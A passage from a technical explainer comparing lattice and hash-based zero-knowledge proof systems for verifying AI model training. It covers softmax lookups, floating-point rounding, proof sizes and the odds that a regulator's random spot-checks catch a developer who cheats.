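VeriLoRA's split also depends on the frozen weights. Opening them took 11.5 seconds at every input length, and the developer can reuse one commitment to them for the whole run. In pretraining, every weight changes at every step, so the developer would have to recommit to all of them each time.

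### Do small weights favour lattices?

Lattice commitments take less work to compute when the committed numbers are smaller. A 4-bit weight needs one base-16 digit, while an 8-bit weight needs two, so committing to the 4-bit weight takes half the work. A hash-based system over a 31-bit field uses a full field element for either weight.

The prover can also use the digits for rounding. After a matrix product, a quantized model scales the 27-bit results back down to 8 bits. If the digits can be negative, dropping the lowest ones rounds to the nearest value. In base 4, 14 is (−2, 0, 1), lowest digit first. Dropping the −2 leaves (0, 1), or 4, and 14 divided by 4 is 3.5, which rounds to 4. A lattice prover needs these digits anyway, whereas other provers would have to add them.

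The built-in proof of shortness limits the length (norm) of the whole vector, not the size of each entry. A table of 5 × 10^7 typical 8-bit numbers has a norm of about 500,000. A proof that the norm is at most twice that would also hold for a table in which one weight is several hundred thousand and the rest are ordinary. The surrounding proof must therefore check the range of every digit separately, as it would with any other commitment. LaBRADOR can show with one dot product that millions of entries are all bits, but then each 8-bit weight takes up eight entries, and verification is slow.

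Nonlinear functions are a harder problem for lattices, though some cause no trouble. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs only two extra values in zkDL, the input's absolute value and a sign bit, and both are small. For an input of −3, these are 3 and 0. Multiplying them gives the output, 0, and the same sign bit sets the gradient to zero in the backward pass.

Language models also use softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. Softmax uses exponentials, which have no simple formula in a finite field, so VeriLoRA splits each input into five parts and looks up the exponential of each part in a public table with 65,536 entries.

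To show that every looked-up value is in the table, the prover uses a sum of fractions. Suppose that the secret values are 2, 5 and 2, and the table contains 2, 3 and 5. The verifier picks a random number, say 20, and the prover shows that

```
1/(20+2) + 1/(20+5) + 1/(20+2)  =  2/(20+2) + 0/(20+3) + 1/(20+5)
```

where the numerators on the right count how often each table entry occurs. Modulo 97, 1/22 is 75 and 1/25 is 66, so both sides come to 216, or 22.

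In VeriLoRA, the prover commits to these fractions, which are no longer small. In a field of 2^128 elements, each fraction has 32 base-16 digits, sixteen times as many as an 8-bit number. A hash-based commitment needs only about four times as much work for a fraction as for an 8-bit number. Jolt's lookups avoid the fractions by committing to vectors that are all zeros except for a single 1. This also takes work, because with Greyhound's parameters, adding one column for each 1 takes 18 × 64 = 1,152 additions.

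Softmax makes up a large part of the total because it needs so many lookups. With 32 attention heads and 4,096 tokens, one layer computes about 540 million softmax values, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for each head. Liang and colleagues found that softmax took 56–64 percent of their proving time for models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, even at 512 tokens.

### Floating-point rounding

Everything so far assumes integer arithmetic, but developers train large models with floating-point numbers. The hardware rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010.

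A matrix product computed this way isn't exactly the sum of its terms, so the sum-check for matrix products doesn't apply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would check each multiplication and addition separately, at about 90 constraints each. A full check of the 4096-wide product would then take 6.2 × 10^12 constraints, about 120,000 times the number of matrix entries, which is too many for any choice of commitment to offset.

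The proposal therefore checks only a sample. The verifier picks 4,605 random entries of the result for the prover to prove, which takes 1.7 billion constraints. This detects a change to 1 percent of the entries with near certainty, but a developer who altered a single entry would have a 99.97 percent chance of going unnoticed. The sample is acceptable evidence of how much computing took place but much weaker evidence that the weights are exactly right.

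Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the system. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a million or more parameters. This can be true only of floating-point proofs, since Kaizen and zkDL have done it for ten million parameters using integer arithmetic.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the protocol that proves a sum is approximately right. It becomes less likely to accept a false claim as the error grows beyond a chosen tolerance. If it works at scale, it could restore most of the savings for floating-point products, but it would also leave a dishonest trainer some room to adjust results within the tolerance at every step.

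The alternative is to train in integers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that its fixed-point version raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 2–3 percent. That result is for fine-tuning, however, and Xia and colleagues treat the accuracy of such number formats in training as an open question.

### What small proofs are worth

For a million training steps, lattice proofs of 100 KB each would take up 100 GB, and hash-based proofs of 300–600 KB each would take up 300–600 GB. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB, so either set of proofs would fit on a drive large enough for the model. Each step of a $100 million run with a million steps costs $100 to compute, and proving it would cost another $800 even at the optimistic factor of eight. Using a lattice proof instead of a hash-based one would save only a tiny fraction of a cent in storage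 per step.

Verification time matters more. At one second per proof, checking a million proofs takes twelve days on one machine. VeriLoRA's proofs take 1.9–3.7 seconds each to verify, so a million would take 22–43 days.

Recursion removes most of this burden. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports step proofs of about 220 KB, so 10,000 of them would total 2.2 GB. Folding merges all the step proofs of a run into one final proof of 4–6 MB. The regulator then receives one file, and it hardly matters whether it is 100 KB or several megabytes.

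In the recursion, the prover has to prove that it checked each earlier proof. The work this takes depends on the number of operations in the check, and a shorter proof can need more of them. Checking a FRI proof with 256 queries takes about 230 million equations with a standard hash function, while checking one of Greyhound's largest proofs directly takes about 11 billion ordinary multiplications. Hachi's check takes less work but still has to cover the large random matrices.

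Small proofs would help if they had to leave a secure facility over a deliberately slow link. At 9,600 bits per second, a 100 KB proof takes 83 seconds to send and a 600 KB proof takes more than eight minutes. If a chip reports only commitments during training, hashes have the advantage. A Merkle root is 32 bytes, while a Greyhound commitment is seven polynomials, or 1,792 bytes. The chip could hash the lattice commitment to 32 bytes, but it would still have to compute that commitment first.

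That computation matters if the developer commits to every step and later proves only those that a regulator picks at random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that Merkle commitments to selected tensors would add 0.5–1.5 percent to the cost of training. By the estimate above, lattice commitments to every matrix would take at least as long as the training. A developer could publish ordinary hashes during the run and make lattice commitments only for the chosen steps, but would then have to prove that both were made from the same matrices. At one byte per entry, hashing the three matrices of one product takes about 800,000 SHA-256 compressions. Flock, the hash-based prototype, could prove these in about 19 seconds on one laptop core.

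With random checks, the speed of the prover determines how much cheating the regulator can detect. Suppose that a run has a million steps, the budget for proofs is 1 percent of the training cost, and a developer cheats in 1 percent of the steps:

| Cost of proving a step, relative to running it | Steps the budget covers | Chance of catching the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10% |
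| 100 times | 100 | 63% |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 99.996% |

At a factor of 100, if the prover became two to two and a half times faster, as Jolt did with lattices, the chance of detection would rise from 63 percent to about 87–92 percent. The proofs for 250 steps would take 25 MB with lattices and at most 150 MB with hashes.
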